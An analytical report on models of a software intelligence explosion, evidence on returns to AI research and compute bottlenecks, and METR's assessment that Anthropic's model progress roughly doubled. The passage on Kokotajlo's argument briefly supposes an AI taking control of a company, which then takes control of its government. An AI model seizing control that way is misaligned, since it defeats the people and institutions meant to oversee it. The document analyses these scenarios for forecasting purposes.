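Let A be a lab's software level, meaning the number of AI workers it can run on each chip, and let R be all the research the lab has ever done. Assume that

A = R^r

The exponent r, the returns to software research, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research, R, doubles. If r is 2, doubling R makes software four times as efficient. If r is 0.5, doubling R makes it only about 1.4 times as efficient. Each doubling of R takes as much new research as everything that came before, so r already allows for ideas getting harder to find.

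Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. The speed of research is then proportional to the number of AI workers, and with suitable units

dR/dt = A = R^r

If r is below 1, software keeps improving, but by a smaller percentage each month. If r is exactly 1, it improves by the same percentage each month, which is exponential growth. If r is above 1, every doubling takes less time than the one before, and the equation reaches infinity at a definite date. No real lab would reach infinity, so the model must stop being accurate before that date.

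Let t be the time left before that date. For r above 1, solving the equation makes A proportional to t^(−r/(r−1)). A follower that moves along the same path with a delay of L has t + L left, so the ratio of the leader's software to the follower's is

(1 + L/t)^(r/(r−1))

With r = 2, the exponent is also 2. If the lead is three months, the ratio is 1.25² = 1.56 when the leader has twelve months left, 2² = 4 when it has three, and 4² = 16 when it has one. The ratio grows even though the follower stays three months behind, because the leader now gets far more done in three months than it did earlier.

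The ratio of the leader's software level to the follower's stays constant when r = 1 and shrinks towards 1 when r is below 1. If r is 0.5, for example, software improves at a constant rate. If both labs start from nothing and the follower starts three months later, it has 75% of the leader's level one year after the leader starts and 95% after five years.

Economists usually write the model differently, starting from the equation dA/dt = δS^λA^(1−β), which Charles Jones published in 1995. S is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. λ is lower when researchers duplicate more of one another's work, and β is higher when ideas get harder to find more quickly. If AI does the research, S is proportional to A, so dA/dt is proportional to A^(1+λ−β), and growth accelerates when λ is greater than β. The returns to research are r = λ/β, so the threshold is again r = 1.

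The initial speed of the feedback also matters, and Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* treats it as a separate parameter from r. For example, r might be only 0.8, but full automation might suddenly make research ten times as fast. Starting from a six-month doubling time, the leader's software would improve about twelvefold in the three months before its follower automated too. A year later, the ratio between the leader's software and the follower's would have fallen to about two. A very large gap is therefore possible even with a low r, but the leader would have to use its advantage quickly.

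### Estimates of the returns to research

To estimate r, researchers divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If both triple every year, r is 1. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) combines four measures of efficiency to estimate that it improves about 2.51-fold a year. The paper focuses mostly on the fall in the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. Staff numbers at the leading labs have grown about 2.36-fold a year, so r is ln 2.51 / ln 2.36, or about 1.07. Tadepalli also collects earlier estimates based on several kinds of software.

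| Software | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models, mostly the cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Language models, another estimate | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

In 2025, Forethought estimated that r was between 1 and 4 and concluded that the feedback would probably overcome diminishing returns. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues get an r of about 1, because they assume that efficiency and research effort both triple each year. Most central estimates are above 1, but nearly all the ranges include 1.

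The gap between labs depends heavily on the exact value of r. Suppose two labs start three months apart with software that doubles in efficiency every six months, so the leader's is about 1.4 times as efficient. That ratio reaches 4 after about 14 months if r is 2, after more than eight years if r is 1.07, and never if r is 1 or lower. The measurements can't yet distinguish these cases. With the same growth in staff, replacing Tadepalli's efficiency figure with Forethought's six-month doubling time would raise r from 1.07 to about 1.6.

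The simple model also treats a large number of weak researchers as equal to a few excellent ones. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does per chip on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less computing power. A runaway requires both to improve fast enough.

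Tadepalli measures capability with METR's time horizon. An AI with a one-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. He estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60% of the research work that still needed people. That is well above what a runaway requires, so slow efficiency progress is the more likely obstacle. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulated cases. Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of a runaway, since it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. A runaway happened in none of the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

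Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and calculate that for this to happen, each extra point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff have reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. That works out to about 9% per point, which is too little. Cunningham and colleagues think even 9% is an overestimate, but they also expect the gain per point to be rising, because recent improvements have helped researchers far more than early ones did. Their result is an average over more than a year, so it could miss a feedback loop that has only recently become strong.

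All of this evidence is weak. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill find some support for r above 1 but consider the data poor and the models misspecified. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs run an experiment giving teams random amounts of labour and computing power or, more cheaply, survey managers on how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers or twice the chips. One reader of Ho and Whitfill's post would rather study what stops AI from doing particular research tasks, such as its inability to keep learning on the job. That seems at least as useful, since we may learn little from past returns to human research about what happens when AI takes over the difficult parts.

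### Whether labs would run out of computing power for experiments

A lab needs chips both to run its AI researchers and to test their ideas. If a million AI researchers share enough chips for a hundred experiments at once, most will have to wait. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives limits on computing power and data as reasons software progress might slow even with a vast automated workforce.

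Davidson sets out the problem in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* with a standard formula from economics. Let Y be the pace of software progress, K the computing power for experiments and N the amount of AI labour, each equal to 1 at the start:

Y = (½K^ρ + ½N^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ describes how easily labour can replace computing power. If ρ is below zero, the two are complements, like cooks and ovens, and a fixed K puts a ceiling on Y. In Davidson's example, ρ is −0.2. A hundred times as much labour then makes progress about six times as fast, and no amount of labour makes it more than 32 times as fast. If ρ were −1, the ceiling would be only twice the original pace.

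A ceiling would eventually stop the acceleration, but a high ceiling would still leave plenty of room for one lab to pull far ahead. If progress levelled off at 32 times the old pace, a three-month lead would equal eight years of progress at the old pace, before any diminishing returns. If it levelled off at twice the old pace, the same lead would equal only six months.

Epoch AI, a research group that Davidson quotes, says it knows of no good estimate of how strongly AI research depends on experiments. It notes that inputs elsewhere in the economy are often complements and thinks this should influence expectations about AI. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily labs can substitute computing power for employees, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If labs responded by buying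 far more of it per employee, the two inputs are probably good substitutes.

They estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power. Above 1, labour can replace computing power well enough for a runaway to be possible, and below 1 a runaway is implausible. The first version of the analysis gives 2.58. The second version, which replaces a lab's total computing power for research with the number of experiments near the size of the largest model that it can afford, gives −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra labour is useless without extra experiments. The results differ so much because labs' largest models grew so quickly that experiments near their size became more expensive even as computing power became cheaper.

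The 27 observations, one for each lab in each year, are too few to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every lab used a third as much computing power for research as for training its models, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate from Epoch AI that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. An incorrect ratio matters little if the true ratio stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their second result could be badly wrong if it changed.

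Forethought's reply to the bottleneck argument is that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a lab could run more experiments on the same chips. This works if small experiments are informative. But if researchers have to test ideas close to the full size of their best model, an algorithm that makes the experiment twice as efficient also makes the full training run twice as efficient. The lab could then train a better model, but it could not run more experiments close to that model's full size. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether results from small models carry over to large ones, and whether AI researchers would be better than human ones at predicting when they do.

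Some evidence suggests that better algorithms often help less without more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that software has improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. They also describe an extreme case in which a lab's computing power for training caps the gains from better algorithms, and progress then stops until the lab gets more chips. But labs may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to build large models. Researchers with a fixed number of chips would look for different algorithms.

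Runaway growth might also begin and then hit the bottleneck. In a comment on the earlier post version of the paper, Whitfill says that if labour becomes harder to substitute for computing power as research expands, the feedback could accelerate for a while and then die out. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar "growth spurt", in which AI improves one part of the training process until the parts it can't improve limit further progress. Even a spurt could give the first lab a large temporary advantage, especially if it happened within a few months.

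The takeoff could still be concentrated even if a bottleneck lasted. The bottleneck would shift the advantage from having the best software towards having the most chips. The biggest owner of data centres could then have the power to steer the takeoff, and that owner may be a government or a different company from the one with the best software.

### Super-exponential growth and its limits

Growth is super-exponential when its percentage rate keeps rising. The model above with r greater than 1 is one example, but Ord shows that growth can be super-exponential without heading for infinity at a fixed date. In his example, a capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If that pattern continued, a lab with a three-month lead would be ahead by a factor of about 1.7 after three months, 3.4 after six and 5.8 after nine. The gap between labs could therefore become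 very large even without a literal singularity.

Ord thinks the standard equations make a singularity look too easy because they treat improvement as continuous. A lab has to design, train and test one AI before that AI can help with the next. If the length of this cycle, which Ord calls the generation time, can't fall below some minimum, a lab can complete only a limited number of cycles by any given date, so capability can't become infinite by then, however much each cycle adds.

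Generation time also affects how far behind a follower can fall. A lab three months behind is at most one generation behind if each generation takes four months, but about thirteen behind if each takes a week. Some improvements, such as rewriting the instructions and tools around a model, take seconds, but Ord expects them to run out quickly unless the model itself improves. Designing better pretraining takes months, and replacing the machines that make chips takes decades.

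Ord expects growth in an intelligence explosion to accelerate at first as AI shortens the generation time. Growth would then settle at a much faster but steady percentage rate once the generation time stops falling, and finally level off at some ceiling. For two labs three months apart on the same path, the gap would widen, then hold steady, then close. If software doubled every month in the steady phase, for instance, the leader would stay eight times ahead until it reached the ceiling, and the follower would reach the same ceiling three months later.

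*Modeling a constant compute automated AI R and D process* similarly predicts that r will fall as software approaches the limit of what its chips can do. If today's software is very far from that limit, r could stay high for a long time, but nobody knows how far away it is. Ord lists limits that come from the hardware, the training data, the type of algorithm and the AI that started the process. Two labs with different algorithms might therefore level off at different levels of capability, which could make the leader's advantage permanent or let the follower overtake it.

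In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse extend the argument from AI research to technology in general. Total human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that the cognitive work AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the work people can do. This makes little difference to total research effort while AI's share is tiny, but once AI contributes about as much as people do, the total would suddenly start growing at close to AI's rate. They expect this to produce a century of technological progress within a decade. Progress would be fastest in fields that need mainly thought or simulation, such as mathematics, and slower in fields like drug development, where experiments take time.

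They illustrate the effect on governments by imagining the last century compressed into ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. If technology sped up this much and human decision-making did not, a lead of a few months would leave rivals and regulators very little time to respond.

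MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect an explosion in industrial production, in which the competitors might be countries. If all countries grow exponentially at the same rate, a country that produces a quarter of the world's output keeps its quarter. If growth is super-exponential, a country with a small lead can become dominant without conquest. Suppose each country's growth rate is proportional to its own output, and one country starts at twice the size of its rival and initially grows at 10% a year while the rival grows at 5%. It would be three times the rival's size after five years and eleven times after nine.

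This country wouldn't have to lead in AI software. In a November 2026 Forethought podcast, Tom Davidson and Avi Parrack discussed whether an American lead in space could compensate for China pulling ahead on Earth during an industrial explosion. The example also assumes that neither country benefits from the other's growth. In the economist Michael Kremer's model of long-run history, which Ord describes, growth accelerated as the population grew because more people produced more ideas. If countries share ideas, accelerating growth in one country helps the rest, and that country's share of world output may hardly rise.

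### Kokotajlo's argument and retraction

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one project could dominate even without an intelligence explosion inside a single lab. He considered a takeoff resembling the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. Since the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead in technology could probably have defeated all the others. At the faster pace, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would give the same advantage. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology, so a project might start a takeoff with one and keep it for a few years.

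One objection is that nobody took over the world during the Industrial Revolution. Kokotajlo answered that spies and imitators then had decades to copy ideas from a whole economy, whereas in an AI takeoff one company might hoard its ideas and rivals would have only a few years, or months, to steal them.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo explained that this argument confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If every project hoards everything, they are like identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows as they accelerate, but the second stays three seconds behind. The two-lab model above makes the same assumption, which is why the follower's delay never changes.

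Now suppose that the leading project makes only 10% of its discoveries itself and gets the other 90% from public research. Kokotajlo compares public research to a strong wind that pushes both cars. The distance between them may still grow slightly, but the time between them falls sharply. For example, a follower that is 90 ideas behind and gains 30 a year is three years behind. If public research speeds up until the follower gains 300 a year, and the gap grows to 120 ideas, the follower is less than five months behind. The original argument depends on the lead staying roughly constant when measured in time, which it does not do here.

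One commenter asked whether the ability to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time. Kokotajlo thought this might be a better way to build the model. The retraction is less damaging under this version, because the leader in the example still has 120 ideas that nobody else has, more than before. But those ideas are a much smaller fraction of what both projects know. Whether they would be enough to dominate depends on whether they include something decisive, such as a way to disable other countries' weapons, or only further small improvements.

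Kokotajlo still thought that if 30% of all strategically relevant research happened inside one company at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, the company could probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had agreed that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't need to fight its government if it could take control of it through lobbying and activism, perhaps after AI had taken control of the company. That seems plausible, but it depends on political skill and luck, which growth models don't describe.

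### Copying, chips and deliberate delay

The retraction shows how much the gap depends on diffusion, which the two-lab model leaves out. If the follower can copy some of the leader's discoveries, its delay shrinks as the takeoff proceeds, and the ratio might not grow even if r is above 1. The model's assumption of full secrecy is extreme, so it is best used to show how large the gap could become if the follower could copy nothing. Only measurements can show how quickly labs actually catch up.

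The model also gives both labs the same number of chips. If one has more, its research is proportionally faster. In the earlier example with r = 2, the leader has twelve months left and the follower fifteen. If the follower has 25% more chips, its fifteen months become twelve and the two finish together. With 50% more chips, it would need only ten months, and its software would overtake the leader's after six. So under strong feedback, a fairly modest advantage in chips can cancel a three-month lead in software, while a leader that also has more chips would pull away even faster.

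A lab with better AI can also earn more and use the money to get more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic feedback can sustain an acceleration even if software feedback alone is too weak, although they expect economic feedback to work more slowly. This could help one company win a longer takeoff, but only if it earns more from its AI than its rivals do, or investors believe it will.

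Computing power may also matter more because some recent models keep improving when they use far more of it on a task than they used on any task in training, according to a November 2026 essay by James Tillman for Forethought. A lab could therefore use an enormous amount of computing power on one important problem, such as finding a more efficient training algorithm, without first training its model on many problems of that size. Tillman expects this to change the AI race. It might let a rich follower reach a breakthrough sooner, or let a rich leader extend its lead.

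The models also assume that every lab goes as fast as possible. A leader that is three months ahead loses its whole lead if it stops for three months to test its systems while the follower carries on. If both labs obey a speed limit, the lead in time can stay the same while the gap in capability remains small. Ord mentions a limit on how much capability may rise each month as one possible restriction. If the limit were 10%, a lab with a three-month lead would never be more than 1.1³, or about 1.33, times as capable as the follower.

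Governments and the public might also slow the labs without intending to affect competition between them. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Such delays would slow the takeoff and give rivals more time to catch up if they affected every lab equally, but they could help decide which lab wins if they affected some labs more than others.

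## Measurements inside AI companies: how much AI speeds up AI research

How far one lab could pull ahead depends partly on how much AI speeds up its research. The most detailed measurement so far comes from inside Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, concludes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

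Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work METR staff did at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

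The data included scores for models that Anthropic had not released. But as Brinsa explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR neither requested nor received access to the models themselves, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR therefore based its conclusions on Anthropic's records and interviews with Anthropic staff, not on its own experiments.

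### The index and the estimate

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. In a simple form of the theory, a model with ability C should get this share of the points on a benchmark of difficulty D:

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

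The constant a sets how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty gets half the points. Because all models and benchmarks are on one scale, the index can compare models tested on different benchmarks. The index works badly once models get nearly everything right. If a is 1, a model four units above a benchmark's difficulty gets 98% and one five units above gets 99%, so the benchmark barely distinguishes them. Anthropic's benchmarks increasingly have this problem.

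Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so a score on Anthropic's index isn't directly comparable to a public score.

Analysts look for an acceleration by fitting one straight line to the scores before a certain date and another to the scores after it, then dividing the second slope by the first. METR got a ratio of about 1.9 for the period since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes as much progress in one year as it would have made in nearly two years at the old pace.

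The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR thought most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR's overall judgement of "about twice" also drew on other evidence, and not everyone on the team agreed with it. The team would not have been surprised if the true figure were close to 1.3 or 3. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarises the finding as Anthropic developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year ago, which leaves out this uncertainty and the restriction to well-specified tasks.

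A point on the index may not always represent the same amount of ability. Every extra degree of temperature is the same increase, but Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units like that. If points are easier to gain near the top of the scale, scores could accelerate while ability rose steadily.

It also matters whether Anthropic's progress sped up permanently or jumped once. METR found a lasting change more plausible after seeing scores for newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that the data also fit a one-time jump when Anthropic's Mythos models arrived, followed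 by a slope 1.63 times the old one. In that case, the lasting acceleration would be nearly a third smaller than METR's main figure suggests.

### Why the estimate falls when other developers are included

The figure of 1.9 compares Anthropic's recent progress with its own earlier progress. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to about 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. It also suggests that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Competitors' scores would then exaggerate their models' abilities, and including them could hide part of a real acceleration.

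In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests instead that Anthropic may have had the same speed-up as OpenAI, a year or so later. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, around the time that reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem step by step before answering, and developers train them with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Anthropic's scores show no such change until late 2025.

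The timing gives this explanation some support. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score from any developer began rising 90% faster in April 2024. METR's comparison period starts one month earlier, so for nearly all of it the best scores were already rising quickly, while Anthropic's were not. But if Anthropic had only been catching up, adding the other developers should have brought METR's estimate down close to 1. It stayed at 1.4, which suggests that catching up explains only part of the acceleration, though METR's estimates are too uncertain to be sure.

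We can't tell from either estimate, 1.9 or 1.4, whether one company is pulling away. If one lab's score has been rising by 10 points a year and a rival's by 20, doubling the first lab's pace only stops it from falling further behind. Comparing the two estimates also doesn't compare Anthropic with its rivals, because the 1.4 includes Anthropic's own models. To find out whether Anthropic was pulling away, METR would have needed the current scores and pace of Anthropic's rivals, including those of their unreleased models, but it had access only to Anthropic.

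Nostalgebraist thinks Anthropic is now improving faster than OpenAI, which would widen a lead if it continued. But OpenAI's own speed-up in 2024 put it ahead for a while, and Anthropic still caught up. An acceleration that comes from a training method can spread to other labs this way. One that comes from using a better AI for research might be harder to copy, so it matters how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI.

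### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but considers this very uncertain. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old one, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more.

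At the time of METR's assessment, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". METR was therefore mostly measuring how much AI helps people, whereas models of a runaway assume that AI does the research itself. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

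If AI has doubled Anthropic's overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates this speedup by treating a model's capability as dependent on the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If the two used to contribute equally to progress and only algorithmic progress sped up, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

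If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally to progress on algorithms, and computing power grows no faster than before, the rate of progress is proportional to the square root of labour. Making progress two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as research speeds up, so Cotra guesses that the current figure is about ten times, which would be like giving each researcher ten days for every calendar day.

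Cotra points out that this is close to the speed-up of about twelve times that Anthropic's staff report. But the result depends heavily on the starting figure. If progress is 1.4 times as fast instead of twice as fast, and the two inputs previously contributed equally, algorithms have to improve only 1.8 times as fast. That takes about three times as much labour, before allowing for new ideas getting harder to find. The calculation shows that a modest acceleration can require a very large speed-up of researchers, but it can't confirm that the acceleration happened.

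### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended on the missing material. METR writes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

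Anthropic said it redacted confidential details so they wouldn't help its competitors speed up. Brinsa quotes Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, as accepting that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish gave the same reason for the redactions and added that the details were commercially sensitive.

Outsiders can examine the published graph and dispute how METR drew the lines, as dprkay did, but they can't check METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI or for expecting no bottleneck in the coming year. METR says that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Publishing everything might not settle the question, since METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

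If Anthropic's reason for the redactions is sincere, it believes it knows things that would help its rivals go faster. This suggests that part of its advantage is knowledge that could leak, not just computers or money. It also means that a leading company has the most reason to hide the evidence that is most useful for judging whether its lead will grow.

### Anthropic's risk reports and its threshold

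Anthropic's public statements have been more cautious than the evidence it held. METR first reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with this conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. It did not agree with the report's argument, and said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if the report had been its only evidence.

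The February report relied partly on a survey of staff. METR thought the survey was not very informative because its sample was small, its answer options were too coarse and its framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR objected more fundamentally that the report overlooked how much AI might accelerate research before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including Anthropic's internal research tests and its monitoring for acceleration.

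*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's second report, points out that by August models were scoring too high on Anthropic's best tests of research tasks for the tests to be much use. In the public version of its report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, though by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version added a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

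METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's safety policy sets two conditions for that kind of acceleration. The company must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI automating research. In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra thought Anthropic had already met it. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed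 from current ones.

This statement doesn't confirm METR's estimate, because the policy counts expected acceleration as well as observed acceleration. The two also use different baselines. METR compared recent progress with March 2024 to October 2025, part of which was relatively slow for Anthropic. If the company had an earlier, faster period, recent progress could be twice METR's baseline but less than twice the policy's.

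### Why code counts and staff surveys mislead

Anthropic has also published much larger numbers. In a securities filing that Infobae reported on in October 2026, Anthropic said Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. In a September post, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

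The increase in code does not mean that Anthropic's models are improving 45 times as fast. AI can write long programs where a person would write short ones, and it makes coding easy enough that engineers try ideas they would previously have dropped. Earlier in 2026 the company had reported an eightfold increase in code. The two comparisons may use slightly different baselines, but if code were a good measure of progress, research would have become several times faster within months, and METR's estimates show no speedup close to that.

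The eightfold figure may still be informative. In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions, the figure implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. For example, if coding and other work are equally important and can partly replace each other, eight times as much code might multiply output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Others at METR disagree.

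The strictest alternative is to assume that each piece of research needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work. If researchers used to spend half their time on coding, even instant coding could only double their research output and the amount of code they produce. Anthropic's code increased far more than that, so this assumption can't be quite right. But the extra code may be worth much less than the earlier code. One reader of Kwa's post observed that teams can test more product ideas at lower cost and still find good ones about as often as before.

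Code that works may also not be good enough to use. In a study summarised in METR's *Notes*, software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI contributions that passed an automated coding benchmark.

The 26% figure has different problems. It relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models, which may share blind spots with the model that did the work. It also depends on what counts as leading a piece of work. AI will probably take over the easier pieces first, so the remaining 74% could contain most of what limits the pace of research.

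Staff surveys measure how productive people feel. The twelvefold figure comes from informal polls on Slack, a workplace messaging service, where employees voted with emoji on how much Anthropic's most capable internal model sped up their own work. METR treated the result as very loose evidence. A researcher can set up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days, but still has to wait for the computers to run it, and the experiment may produce nothing useful.

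Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains what the staff's earlier estimate of a fourfold gain would mean if taken literally. Anthropic would have to be indifferent between keeping its AI and losing it but having every technical employee work four times as fast, including in meetings. The post calls a speed-up that large very unlikely.

It has become hard to measure the speedup from AI with an experiment. METR had found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower in early 2025. When it started a larger trial that August, more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain that this probably made the measured benefit too low, since the people who gained most were likely to stay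 away. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once. The experiment probably errs in the opposite direction from the surveys, by an unknown amount.

### Tasks that need judgement, and evidence from other companies

Most benchmarks use tasks that a computer can grade, but much of research is deciding what to try. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update on public models, adds longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests. The results, summarised in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), show that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models do worse when a task calls for judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff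 found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

This makes it risky to treat a doubling on AECI as a doubling of research ability. A lab whose AI writes excellent code but chooses poor experiments would still depend on its best human researchers, whom rivals can hire. But an AI that only implements ideas can still speed up research a great deal if implementation was holding people back.

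OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published some data on how AI performs in their own research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these data with forecasts extrapolated from benchmarks. One extrapolation implied that by September 2026 the best AI would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Even when Naam used benchmark scores for the same models, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's.

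These figures are a good reason to doubt that benchmark results carry over to real research. However, the 80% success requirement is demanding, and a company's real work may include requests that nobody could fulfil, which would hold the success rate down however capable the AI became. The figures also measure something different from METR's assessment. Success on individual tasks doesn't measure how fast a company's models are improving, and an AI that fails often could still save a lot of time if people can quickly spot its mistakes.

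The companies' other figures are not much help in comparing how fast their research is moving. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has reported that AI generates half of Google's new code. That share is lower than Anthropic's, but the difference could reflect different products or counting methods as easily as slower research. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI in 2026 testing how well it monitors its AI agents, but they did not test how fast its research was moving.

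One objection to Naam's argument is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies, so that their data are a poor guide to the leading models. Anthropic's AI might then already be much more useful for research than its rivals' AI, which would make a widening lead more plausible. Naam points out that Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's on how its AI performs in real work, so outsiders can't test this objection.

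## Comparisons between developers: how large the leads are and how fast rivals catch up

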